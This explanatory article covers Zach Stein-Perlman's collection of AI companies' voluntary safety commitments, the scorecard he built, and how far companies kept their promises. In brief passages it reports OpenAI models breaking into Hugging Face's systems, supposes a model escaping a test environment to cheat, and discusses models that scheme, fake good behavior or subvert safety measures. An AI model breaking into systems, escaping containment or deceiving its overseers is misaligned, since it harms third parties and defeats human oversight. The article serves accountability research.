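# Zach Stein-Perlman's list of AI companies' safety commitments and how far they were kept

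## What is the list, and which promises does it collect?

Companies that develop the most capable AI models have made many public promises about safety, including to test new models for dangerous abilities, to protect them from theft and, in some circumstances, not to release them. Most of these promises are voluntary, and they are scattered across government announcements, company blogs and policy documents. In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows what AI companies do about safety, gathered them on a single web page. The page mainly collects promises. Most of his judgments on whether companies kept them appear in other pieces, some by him and some by journalists who interviewed him.

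Stein-Perlman had been posting about the field on his forum since early 2023. *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, called him an independent researcher. He compiled reading lists of ideas for AI companies and collected their statements on governance. He also wrote a post each time a leading company published a safety framework, a policy on how it will test for severe risks and respond to them: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind the following May.

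On 30 April 2024 Stein-Perlman launched a website, AI Lab Watch. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) he described it as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me", though a friend did most of the web development. For its main feature, a scorecard, he listed actions that companies could take to make AI safer and graded several companies on them. The site also had a resources section, which held the page of commitments and, as he announced in *New page*, pages on the companies' policy advocacy and on "integrity incidents".

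Stein-Perlman announced the page in a short post, "AI companies' commitments", which he published on AI Lab Watch and cross-posted to forums on 31 May 2024. He called the page the best among the resources, said he meant to keep it up to date, and asked readers to send him promises he had missed that were relevant to AI safety and extreme risks or "otherwise notable". In the rest of the post he argued briefly about what companies ought to promise, but he advised readers to skim the page instead.

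He also said in the post that the page had no connection to the scorecard. By July 2025 the scorecard on AI Lab Watch (2025) graded seven companies on what they were doing rather than what they had promised. They included the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has signed neither of the two large sets of promises described below. A company can therefore be graded even if it has made almost no promises, and making many does not imply a good grade. Stein-Perlman has since moved on to researching donation opportunities, and his profile lists the site as a former project.

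The two large sets are the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. Companies joined them in stages.

| Promises | Date of joining | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| | July 2024 | Apple |
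| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | White House signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. Newcomers: G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |
| | Later | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

### The White House commitments

The Biden administration announced the first set on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight numbered promises, each with a paragraph or more of detail. The companies intended them to hold until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Stein-Perlman picked out six promises as the most relevant to safety. They don't exactly match the official numbering, because the promise to advance safety research appears in the details under red-teaming and again under a later heading about societal risks, rather than under its own number.

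Red-teaming means having people try to make a model misbehave or cause harm, to find its weaknesses. The companies promised to do this with their own staff and outside experts for every major public release the text covers. They agreed to focus on biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, a model's use of tools (including control of physical equipment), its capacity to copy itself, and bias. They also promised to advance research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and on making models harder to misuse. The text sets no amount of money, staff or computing power for this research, so almost any research program would satisfy this promise.

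Each company promised to set up or join a forum where companies could agree on safety standards and share information about dangerous abilities or attempts to get around safeguards. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for this kind of work, five days after the announcement. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among the founders.

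The security promise covers model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the developer can't apply later safeguards to the copy. The companies agreed to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it, to store and handle the weights in a suitably secure environment, and to run a program for detecting insider threats that matches the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets.

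The next promise is to reward outsiders who find flaws. Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to people who report security holes. The signatories promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for reports of weaknesses in their AI systems, such as unsafe behavior, or to add those systems to their existing bounty programs. The sixth promise is to publish a report with each significant new model in scope. It should cover the company's safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous abilities as far as it can responsibly disclose them, along with the model's important limitations, its likely effects on society and the results of adversarial testing.

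The remaining official promises are about marking AI-generated sound and images, studying societal risks such as discrimination, and building AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer. They have less to do with the extreme risks that Stein-Perlman was tracking.

A scope clause at the start of the text limits which models the promises cover, and its wording changed between the first and second rounds of signatures. In July 2023, as Ee and O'Brien quote it, the text applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. A company that lagged behind OpenAI could have released its best model yet without having any obligations for it. Under the September text, promises that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than "the current most advanced model produced by the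 company making the commitment".

Even the second wording doesn't make clear what "current" refers to. If it means the company's best model on the day it signed, the clause only delays the promises until the company builds a better one, after which they cover every model more capable than the original. If it means the company's best model at the time of each release, the promises only ever cover a new flagship, and a cheaper model released a month later is exempt, however capable it is. Stein-Perlman evidently took the first view, since he noted on the page that all the relevant companies had by then passed the point at which the promises apply. On that reading, no major developer could still use the scope clause to exempt a new top model.

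The clause limits only the promises that mention particular models, including those on red-teaming, model weights, bounties and public reports. The promises on information sharing and safety research are general, so they applied from the day of signing.

The text doesn't link test results to decisions. Ee and O'Brien noticed that companies promised to red-team their models without saying how the results would affect release. The text doesn't require a company to brief its senior managers on the findings before they approve a launch. It also includes no guidance on how a company should decide whether to let the public download a model's weights, a question on which Meta and most of the other signatories disagreed. A developer could find that its model gives real help with biological weapons, publish a report that mentions the finding, release the model anyway and still have kept all its promises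 on red-teaming and reporting.

### The Seoul commitments

The second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, addresses that gap. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced it at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, ten days before Stein-Perlman's post. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a public database of AI policy documents, gives the full text and the sixteen original signatories. Nine of them had already made the White House commitments. Most of the other seven were from outside the United States, including Mistral AI in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai in China. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted four later signatories in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still gives a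 total of twenty.

In the preamble, the companies reaffirm nearly the whole White House list as current best practice, including red-teaming and work on the world's great challenges. The new material is in paragraphs I to VIII, grouped under three "outcomes". It applies only to frontier AI, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones.

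The first five paragraphs describe how a company should manage severe risks:

- **I.** The company assesses the risks of its frontier models across their whole life, always before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where it will be used and how well the safeguards work. It should also take account of evaluations by outsiders, again as appropriate.
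- **II.** It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and it monitors how close its models come to them. It should explain how it chose the thresholds and give concrete examples of intolerable situations. It should also seek input from trusted parties, including its home government where appropriate.
- **III.** It states how it will find and apply measures to keep risks within the thresholds, such as changes to the model's behavior or strong security for unreleased weights.
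- **IV.** It lays down what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the line. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no measures can keep the risk below the thresholds.
- **V.** It keeps investing in its ability to do all of this, and both contributes to and learns from emerging standards and science.

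Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that would enable an untrained person to produce a dangerous pathogen. Under paragraph I, the company tests for that ability, and under II it compares the result with the threshold. If the model exceeds the threshold, the company applies the safeguards it described under III, perhaps a filter that blocks the relevant answers, and then judges whether the remaining risk is tolerable. If the risk is not tolerable and nothing else would make it so, paragraph IV bars the company from releasing the model or developing it further. The White House text does not include this last step.

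Paragraph IV is the strongest promise in either set, but its weakness is that the company sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards suffice. A threshold may be based on a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but doesn't specify who should be able to do so.

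The second outcome, accountability, has one paragraph, VI, in which the companies promise to follow the first five. To do this, they are to create internal governance rules, keep reviewing them, and assign clear roles and enough resources to the work.

The third outcome is transparency. In VII the companies promise to tell the public how they carry out the commitments above, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments. In VIII they promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety framework and their adherence to it, so a company that involves no outsiders can meet this commitment by saying so.

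In the Seoul text, each signatory also promised to show how it was meeting the commitments by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held almost nine months later in Paris in February 2025. Companies may change their approach afterwards if they say so publicly and give reasons. Publication is the easiest promise in the set to check, because a checker only needs to see whether the company published a framework in time. In the week of the Paris summit, Stein-Perlman described it as a promise to make "something like an RSP", using the name of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a general term for safety frameworks, and reported that about half of the companies had done so.

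### Promises by single companies

The White House text allowed for individual companies to go further, and the page also has entries for such promises. For example, Microsoft endorsed all the White House commitments in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) and said it was independently making several others. Microsoft's accompanying document (2023) lists fourteen items.

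Several of Microsoft's promises are firmer than the shared White House text. Microsoft promised that, before release, at least one independent outside expert would red-team any new, highly capable model it trained itself, with tests for dangerous capabilities. It would share summaries of the results with "key stakeholders", a term it did not define. It also promised to write a safety plan before training such a model, whereas the White House promises on testing apply to public releases. If one of its own systems used a highly capable model to control critical infrastructure, that system would have "safety brakes", meaning it could detect unintended behavior and disengage.

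The wording about models that Microsoft "may train itself in the future" matters because many of its AI products at the time ran on OpenAI's models. For the OpenAI models it sold through its cloud service, Microsoft promised only to refer customers to whatever red-teaming results OpenAI made available.

Other items are political. Microsoft said it would support licensing for the development and deployment of highly capable models, a national registry of high-risk AI systems, and "know-your-customer" rules like those that require banks to verify their clients' identities. Support for licensing is harder for an outsider to check than the existence of a published safety plan, because it depends on what the company tells legislators over several years, some of it in private.

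In comments under the launch post a few weeks before he announced the page, Stein-Perlman checked the exact wording of two other supposed promises. One was OpenAI's July 2023 promise to Superalignment, its team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date, for use over four years. A commenter called this a huge commitment. Stein-Perlman disagreed, because the promise covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured. The industry's computing power was growing exponentially, so a fixed quantity would shrink as a share. If OpenAI's stock doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be little more than 1% of the total by 2027. He added that he would welcome 20% of all OpenAI's computing power, or even 5%. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, and people familiar with the team's work told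 Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised share.

The other case was a reported promise to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before their release. A commenter had pointed to a Politico report that only Google DeepMind had given the institute such access. Stein-Perlman replied that the access DeepMind gave seemed very limited, since the institute apparently saw only a version with the safety training and filters already in place. He also suspected that Politico was wrong about the promise and that the companies had never made it.

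## What did he think companies should promise, and is it worth counting kept promises?

In a short post on AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman argues that when a company finds a safety measure worth taking, it should take it, announce that it is doing so and, where relevant, demonstrate it. Announcing the measure draws attention to it and makes the company more likely to follow through. It also earns the company credit and helps get other companies to do the same.

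Without the demonstration, a company can get credit just by writing a blog post. Outsiders have to take its word that it guards its model weights well, unless it hires a security firm to try to steal them and publishes the result. Publishing the result also gives competitors a standard to match.

Stein-Perlman also wanted companies to explain their plans for various situations, at least internally, and to keep those plans distinct from binding commitments. A company should be free to change a plan when it learns more, but readers who took the plan for a promise will think the company broke it. Anthropic made this distinction in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In it, Anthropic publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade its own progress on them.

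### Promises that depend on warning signs

People disagree about how dangerous AI will become, which makes it hard for them to agree on what a company should promise. Stein-Perlman's solution was to make the promise conditional on the danger. Someone who doubts that a model will ever help an amateur build a biological weapon can still accept a promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model can do so. If the doubter is right, the company never has to add them. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) likewise argued four months later that people who disagree about whether major risks are imminent can still agree on what should happen if they appear.

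Safety frameworks are built on this idea, and Stein-Perlman pointed to them in the post. The condition doesn't remove the disagreement entirely, because a skeptic and someone more worried may both sign the promise and then argue about which test result counts as a warning sign.

OpenAI had to act on such a promise in August 2026, after determining that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards, and this was the first time the company had paused any part of its AI development over safety.

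It is hard to say how much of this was due to the promise, because a few weeks earlier other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, but also that the break-in had underscored the urgency. The company might have stopped because of the threshold alone.

### Promises that depend on competitors

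Some measures only work if everyone takes them. For these, Stein-Perlman proposed that a company promise to act if it is assured that all other frontier companies will too, and explain how it could get that assurance.

Suppose four companies, A, B, C and D, lead the field, and each thinks a three-month halt in training would give it time to protect its models against theft. If A halts alone, it falls three months behind, and the other three release powerful models about as soon as they would have anyway. So A doesn't promise to halt. But A could publish a promise to halt for three months if B, C and D do the same, and specify that it would accept verification by an auditor who can inspect every company's data-center records. If the others make matching promises and admit the auditor, all four can halt on an agreed date. If D refuses, A doesn't have to halt, and the public knows that D refused.

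Anthropic's policy shows how a company arrives at this kind of promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company rolled this back in February 2026. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

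The older promise also had an escape clause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), giving his personal views rather than Anthropic's, wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones.

Version 3.0 has an appendix of promises that depend on what competitors do. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In the scenario closest to Stein-Perlman's proposal, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed those competitors' safety measures, and to delay its own development and deployment until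 it does.

If Anthropic is company A and has strong evidence about B and C but can't tell what D is doing, the condition isn't met and this promise requires nothing. Stein-Perlman's version would also fail in that case, but he asked companies to say in advance how they could get the missing assurance, which Anthropic doesn't do. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

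The two conditions also differ in timing. Stein-Perlman's depends on what the other companies will do, so four companies could all start together, while Anthropic's depends on what competitors can already show. If all four adopted Anthropic's wording, each could wait for the other three to go first.

Anthropic also says that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it would delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained the risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

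### Three promises no company had made

Stein-Perlman ended the post with a list of commitments he thought would be good but had not seen from any company as of May 2024. The first was to stop deploying a model once it has demonstrably tried to escape.

OpenAI has since done something like this without having promised it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. It then built new tests and monitoring and restored limited access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company responded to the Hugging Face break-in by quarantining the weights of the model chiefly responsible and pausing some training. It also told staff that if they can't dismiss one of the most severe alerts as false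 within 30 minutes, they should pause the activity behind it.

Of these, the 30-minute rule comes closest to a standing promise, but it covers the activity that set off the alert, so a company could stop that activity and still deploy the model later. Stein-Perlman's one-line version would also need more detail. If a model broke out of a test environment only to look up the answers, its developer could argue that it was cheating rather than trying to escape.

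The second missing promise was a concrete commitment to use external auditors, for example to assess risks before a release. Microsoft's 2023 promise to have an outside expert red-team its most capable models is close to this, but an auditor would also check the company's reasoning about whether to release a model, in addition to attacking it.

Anthropic has since promised more than this. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits it to an outside review whenever a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the risk. The reviewing organization must have no financial interest in Anthropic. It sees a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks it to publish its comments within 30 days.

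Anthropic's own leadership and trustees decide whether a report meets those conditions. According to the company's log of changes, Anthropic (2026), in April 2026 it strengthened the role of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can now request a review itself, and it approves the choice of reviewers. The reports don't come out with each new model, so an outside review may begin after the model is already in use, whereas Stein-Perlman's example was an audit before deployment.

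Anthropic also promises to have a third party review, about once a year, whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. This directly checks whether promises were kept, but it is limited because the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic sent a risk report to its board as required without assessing whether the report was right.

The third gap was whistleblower protection. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to promise not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticize the company, or discourage people from publishing concerns in any other way. He made exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous information. That month, OpenAI was facing criticism for requiring departing employees to sign such agreements to keep equity they had already earned. It has since removed the requirement, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

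The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. The promise in Anthropic's current policy is narrower than the one Stein-Perlman asked for. Anthropic may still offer an agreement with such a clause, but the clause can't stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. It could still stop a former employee from making complaints unrelated to safety.

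Two companies have also published their rules for handling whistleblowers, OpenAI in October 2024 and Anthropic in December 2025. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a group that campaigns for whistleblower protections, reported that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published only fragments of theirs or nothing at all. Anthropic's document covered suspected breaches of its safety framework, while other misconduct fell under policies the company hadn't published.

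Publishing a whistleblowing policy at least lets outsiders criticize it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that OpenAI's policy had few specific protections and noted that complaints went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their policies in 2026, and Anthropic added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

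### The case against a wall of shame

By May 2024 Stein-Perlman had listed companies' promises and formed a view of what was missing from the list. The obvious next step would have been to mark each promise as kept or broken. Later, on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested something similar, a watchdog with a "wall of shame" to deter companies from backing away from their safety promises.

Stein-Perlman replied that he was tracking such things but had no up-to-date page, and that he wasn't loudly calling companies out. He was open to advising someone who wanted to, or perhaps hiring them. But he thought a wall of shame would discourage companies from making promises substantial and specific enough to break. It would also rank companies wrongly, because a company that makes real promises and breaks some of them tends to be better than one that never makes any.

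Stein-Perlman thought companies' safety policies were so weak, vague and opaque that a company could comply with its own and still be unsafe. A wall of shame wouldn't catch this, and he expected it to be a bigger problem than clear violations. He concluded that tracking compliance was "overrated" compared with asking how well a company was doing on safety.

As a fix, the reader proposed a table with a column for each company and a row for each thing that companies should do. A cell would be black if the company never said it would do the thing, orange if it said it would, and green if it does it. A company that broke a promise would then rank above one that never made it.

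This does solve the ranking problem. Suppose the table has ten rows. Company A promises all ten things and does seven of them, company B promises the two easiest and does both, and company C promises nothing and does nothing. If we score companies by the share of promises they kept, B gets 100%, A gets 70% and C gets no score. In the table, A has seven green cells and three orange, B has two green and eight black, and C has ten black.

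Stein-Perlman agreed that this was progress, but said that nearly all the commitments were still too weak or vague, and weren't standardized. Each row needs a definite action, and many promises, such as the White House commitment to advance safety research, don't contain one. Another weakness is that a company can turn a black cell orange just by making an announcement. Stein-Perlman wrote that it is easy to talk about the future, so it was better to focus on things other than commitments.

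Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had made a similar objection to Stein-Perlman's own work in 2024. The first version of the AI Lab Watch scorecard gave companies points for some promises as well as for actions. Hendrycks complained that it gave too many points for voluntary, "easily breakable" commitments, which he thought nobody should trust. Another commenter thought a company should get no credit for security until it demonstrates that it protects its model weights.

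Hendrycks wasn't entirely consistent. In the same comment, he was surprised that Microsoft had scored only 1% on risk assessment, since it had signed the White House commitments and so, he reasoned, must be checking for the relevant dangers. He was treating a company's signature as evidence of what it does, the inference he objected to elsewhere.

He also thought the scorecard concentrated on AI escaping human control while presenting itself as a general safety tracker, and that it underrated large, established companies on security and internal governance. He considered it too idiosyncratic to put any social pressure on companies. Stein-Perlman thanked him for the feedback and said he disagreed with some of his factual claims.

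### Grading practices instead

Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard from scratch and relaunched it in May 2025, judging all seven companies by the same standard, his own. Counting kept promises means judging each company by the standard it chose for itself, so a company can do well by choosing a low one.

Each category had a score and a weight, and a company's total was the weighted average. Stein-Perlman set the weights by how important a category currently was for safety and how much the criteria in it revealed about a company. Five of the seven categories show how far the companies were from what he wanted:

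| What the company should do | Anthropic | Range of the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether its models have dangerous capabilities | 44% | 0–34% |
| Prepare for models that fake good behavior and subvert safety measures to gain power | 4% | 2–8% |
| Do and publish safety research, and help outside researchers | 70% | 0–52% |
| Prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse | 14% | 0–9% |
| Prepare to protect weights and code from the most capable attackers | 3% | 0–5% |

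Anthropic's total was about 28%, close to the equal-weight average of its five scores above: (44 + 4 + 70 + 14 + 3) ÷ 5 = 27%. Without the research score, that average falls to 16%. Across all five scores, the other six companies' equal-weight averages range from about 20% down to about 2%.

The total therefore depends a good deal on how much weight research gets. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) said he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

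Another commenter under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* liked the breakdown of each company's practices but wanted the percentages removed, and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. A score is most naturally read as the share of Stein-Perlman's criteria that a company met, with more important criteria counting for more. It isn't an estimate of how likely the company is to avoid a disaster. A commenter on the 2024 version had already warned against confusing the two, since a company could rank first and still pose an unacceptable risk.

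Stein-Perlman wrote on the site, "I endorse the words more than the numbers," and called the weights and individual scores largely judgment calls. That makes the scores harder to check than whether a company kept a promise to publish a safety framework, since two people may well disagree on whether its preparations against misuse deserve 14% or 30%.

In September 2025 Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site, though he said he might return to it or hand it to someone else. The scores therefore predate Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, its promises on outside review, and OpenAI's pause over Astra.

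## How far had companies kept their promises, by his account?

Stein-Perlman made his first company-by-company assessment on 21 May 2024, the day the British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments. He went through the text paragraph by paragraph in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) and noted which companies were already complying. He wrote these notes "off the top of my head" from public information and invited corrections. The companies still had almost nine months to publish their safety frameworks, so a company that had done nothing hadn't yet missed the deadline.

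### Where companies stood when they signed

Stein-Perlman thought Google and Anthropic were doing good risk assessment for dangerous capabilities, and that OpenAI probably was too, though it hadn't published details. Meta did some testing of whether its models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, but he thought it should test for these risks better and cover more of them. He wrote that no other company was doing any such assessment, though from public information he could only know that none had reported any.

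He also found that no company was giving outside evaluators good access before release. In his view, hiring outside red-teamers didn't count, because a proper evaluation needs people skilled at bringing out a model's full ability.

On thresholds, safeguards and responses, he found something to report only for the three companies that had published safety frameworks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
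|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | General descriptions, with the next threshold largely translated into test results | General descriptions | General descriptions |
| Safeguards | Promised before a model reaches the next threshold, but not concrete | Promised to reduce risk to an acceptable level, by unclear means | Promised a plan after tests show warning signs |
| Response if a model reaches a threshold | Pause until the safeguards are in place | Add safeguards, or pause as a "last resort" | Make a plan |

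A model would reach one of Google's thresholds if it enabled an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe cyberattacks. A threshold like this can't trigger anything until the company decides which test results would show that a model has reached it. Anthropic had mostly done this for its next threshold, but OpenAI and Google hadn't.

Stein-Perlman skipped the Seoul text's paragraphs on continued investment and internal accountability as "too meta to evaluate". Transparency was hard to judge because, under the text, companies may share sensitive details privately with governments, and he could see only what they made public. He could recall only one statement about such sharing, from Anthropic. He found no company that explicitly explained how outsiders were involved in assessing its risks, although the Seoul commitment is only to explain this.

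He called the Seoul text the best possible commitment short of every company adopting a specific framework, but he thought it left out a lot. His paragraph-by-paragraph check couldn't cover how high a company sets its thresholds or whether its safeguards are sufficient. He considered both crucial but hard to write commitments about. He regretted that the text didn't mention scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it, or ways to keep such a model from doing harm. It also didn't cover companies using their own models internally to develop AI, which he thought might be a large source of risk.

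### GPT-4o and the missing scorecard

In the Seoul post, Stein-Perlman criticized OpenAI most sharply. On 13 May, OpenAI had released the model GPT-4o and said it had evaluated the model's safety under its Preparedness Framework and in line with its voluntary commitments. It reported that GPT-4o posed no more than "medium" risk in any category.

In the framework, OpenAI had promised to maintain a public scorecard, unrelated to the one on AI Lab Watch. It would give separate ratings, before and after safeguards, for cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI had published neither this scorecard nor its test results, and Stein-Perlman wrote that the company was "clearly failing" at transparency.

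In late July OpenAI added a "risk scorecard" to its page about GPT-4o, but it gave only an overall rating of medium. Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI had promised a rating for each category. He was most frustrated that the company took credit for following its framework without acknowledging the gaps. He thought it would probably have been fine if OpenAI had admitted it was behind schedule and explained its plan.

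OpenAI had broken its promise to publish the scorecard, but it released the full version on 8 August, almost three months after the model, along with the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's safety tests. The model scored low in three categories and medium in persuasion, according to Neowin's *Inside GPT-4o*. These ratings match what OpenAI had announced in May, so the problem was that outsiders couldn't check the announcement at the time.

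Stein-Perlman welcomed the report in a post also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, but complained, among other things, that OpenAI didn't say in the text what its graph showed, which was that the model clearly helped people with tasks related to creating biological threats. Two outside groups, METR and Apollo Research, had tested the model, but only after OpenAI had released its text version. He thought this was better than nothing, but that testing before release would have been much better.

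Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. Stein-Perlman didn't think a short final round of testing was necessarily a serious problem, since a company can test a slightly earlier version and leave a margin for improvement. He first argued that OpenAI's framework had committed it to testing the final model well, but later added that the wording might be ambiguous.

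### Failing repeatedly while mostly complying

In July 2024, a year after the first White House commitments, Transformer asked Stein-Perlman how the companies had done. The article reported his view that they had repeatedly failed to meet commitments, and also that most companies were technically meeting most of them.

Companies could have failed repeatedly and still have kept their promises in most cases. Seven companies signed in the first round, and Stein-Perlman had picked out six promises as most relevant to safety, which makes 42 cases to check. If companies had failed in eight of them, for example, they would still have complied in 81%.

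The wording of the promises also made compliance easy, for example on bug bounties. OpenAI's bounty program excluded issues with its models, which Stein-Perlman counted as a failure because the promise covers them. The programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment, but they excluded jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and cases where a model helps with misuse. Stein-Perlman said that even a bounty that excludes many issues with models "arguably complies". He seems to have required only that a program cover some of them.

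The White House text is more specific about self-replication, which it names as something to test for. Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test for it. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company didn't test specifically for self-replication but did assess whether its models could carry out cyber operations autonomously, which could be considered a precursor. If a model can't carry out those operations, it probably can't copy itself either, but if it can, Meta would still need to run the test it promised.

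That summer Stein-Perlman returned to OpenAI's Superalignment promise. OpenAI told US senators that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company rather than one team. He first called this "straightforward gaslighting". He later clarified that OpenAI's original announcement had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence and had said that many teams would contribute.

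He concluded that OpenAI had violated the spirit of the promise by denying the team computing power and giving it no plan for when it would get any. The promise's wording allowed OpenAI four years, so it could wait until 2027 to give safety research any of the computing power.

### Did companies promise to let Britain test their models?

In spring 2024 the Center for AI Safety, citing Politico, wrote in AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #34* that leading companies had committed to letting the UK AI Safety Institute test their models before release. It reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to do so. Stein-Perlman suspected that the companies had never made this promise, in which case they could not have broken it.

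The supposed promise dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. But the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the session's official statement, records only that the companies and governments recognized the importance of collaborating on tests. Governments took on a growing role in ensuring outside evaluations happen, and no company promised to hand over a model.

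Other official documents support Sunak's version. In its summary of the summit, the UK government wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. In May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute referred to "the testing agreement at Bletchley" and reported real engagement from leading companies.

After a reader questioned its newsletter's claim that the companies had made a commitment, the Center for AI Safety changed the newsletter's opening to quote Sunak's announcement instead. In the comments, the newsletter's writer argued that there had probably been a verbal agreement and that the companies had violated its spirit, but that it would be wrong to accuse them of breaking specific written commitments. The writer relied mainly on Sunak's speech and a British government press release, and added that the companies hadn't disputed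 the agreement when journalists asked about it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had only called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

The companies' silence is weak evidence here, because a company might also stay quiet to avoid publicly contradicting a prime minister. The newsletter's list contains either three broken promises or none, depending on how a checker reads it.

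The testing was still voluntary in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, though it had shared a preview of Mythos in April and the institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### The frameworks of February 2025

The Seoul commitments were easier for Stein-Perlman to check because they had a deadline. In the week of the Paris summit, he reported that about half of the companies had published a safety framework, and he reviewed the new ones, including those from Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon. He called all the new frameworks "vague and weak".

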